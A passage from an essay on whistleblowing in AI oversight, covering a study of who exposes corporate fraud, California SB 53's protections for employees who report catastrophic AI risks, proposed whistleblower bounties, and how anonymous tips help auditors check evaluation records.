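Auditors and prosecutors can ask for any document they know about. An insider can tell them about the fifteenth evaluation, which nobody listed, or reveal that a manager told the team not to log a problem. Insiders may also know what Moreau believed when signing, which test logs can't show. After receiving no answers to some of its detailed questions, the attorney general's office has asked anyone with information relevant to its OpenAI case to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

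In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors or the financial regulator did. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The sample also excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

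In the same study, 82% of the named employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks. The act's special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, but not proof. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the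 disclosures to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The engineer who ran Larkfield's crashed evaluation would probably qualify. A salesperson who overheard her discussing it probably wouldn't, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Neither law clearly helps an evaluator who works for an outside firm, which could lose its access to the model if it complained. Contracts can help by stating that confidentiality terms don't apply to reports to a regulator.

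SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward, but Brundage and colleagues include bounties for them at AAL-4, for instance for revealing computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. A bounty could be worth more than the shares an employee might lose if a launch failed, but it could also tempt someone to wait until a small problem grew into one that earned a larger bounty. Paying only for information that an auditor corroborates would discourage false reports, and paying more for early reports would give people less reason to wait.

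An anonymous tip rarely proves that an entry is false, because the sender may be mistaken or have a grudge, but it can help an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who receives the message "check whether evaluation nine finished" can open one saved output instead of searching months of files, and doesn't need to know who sent the message.
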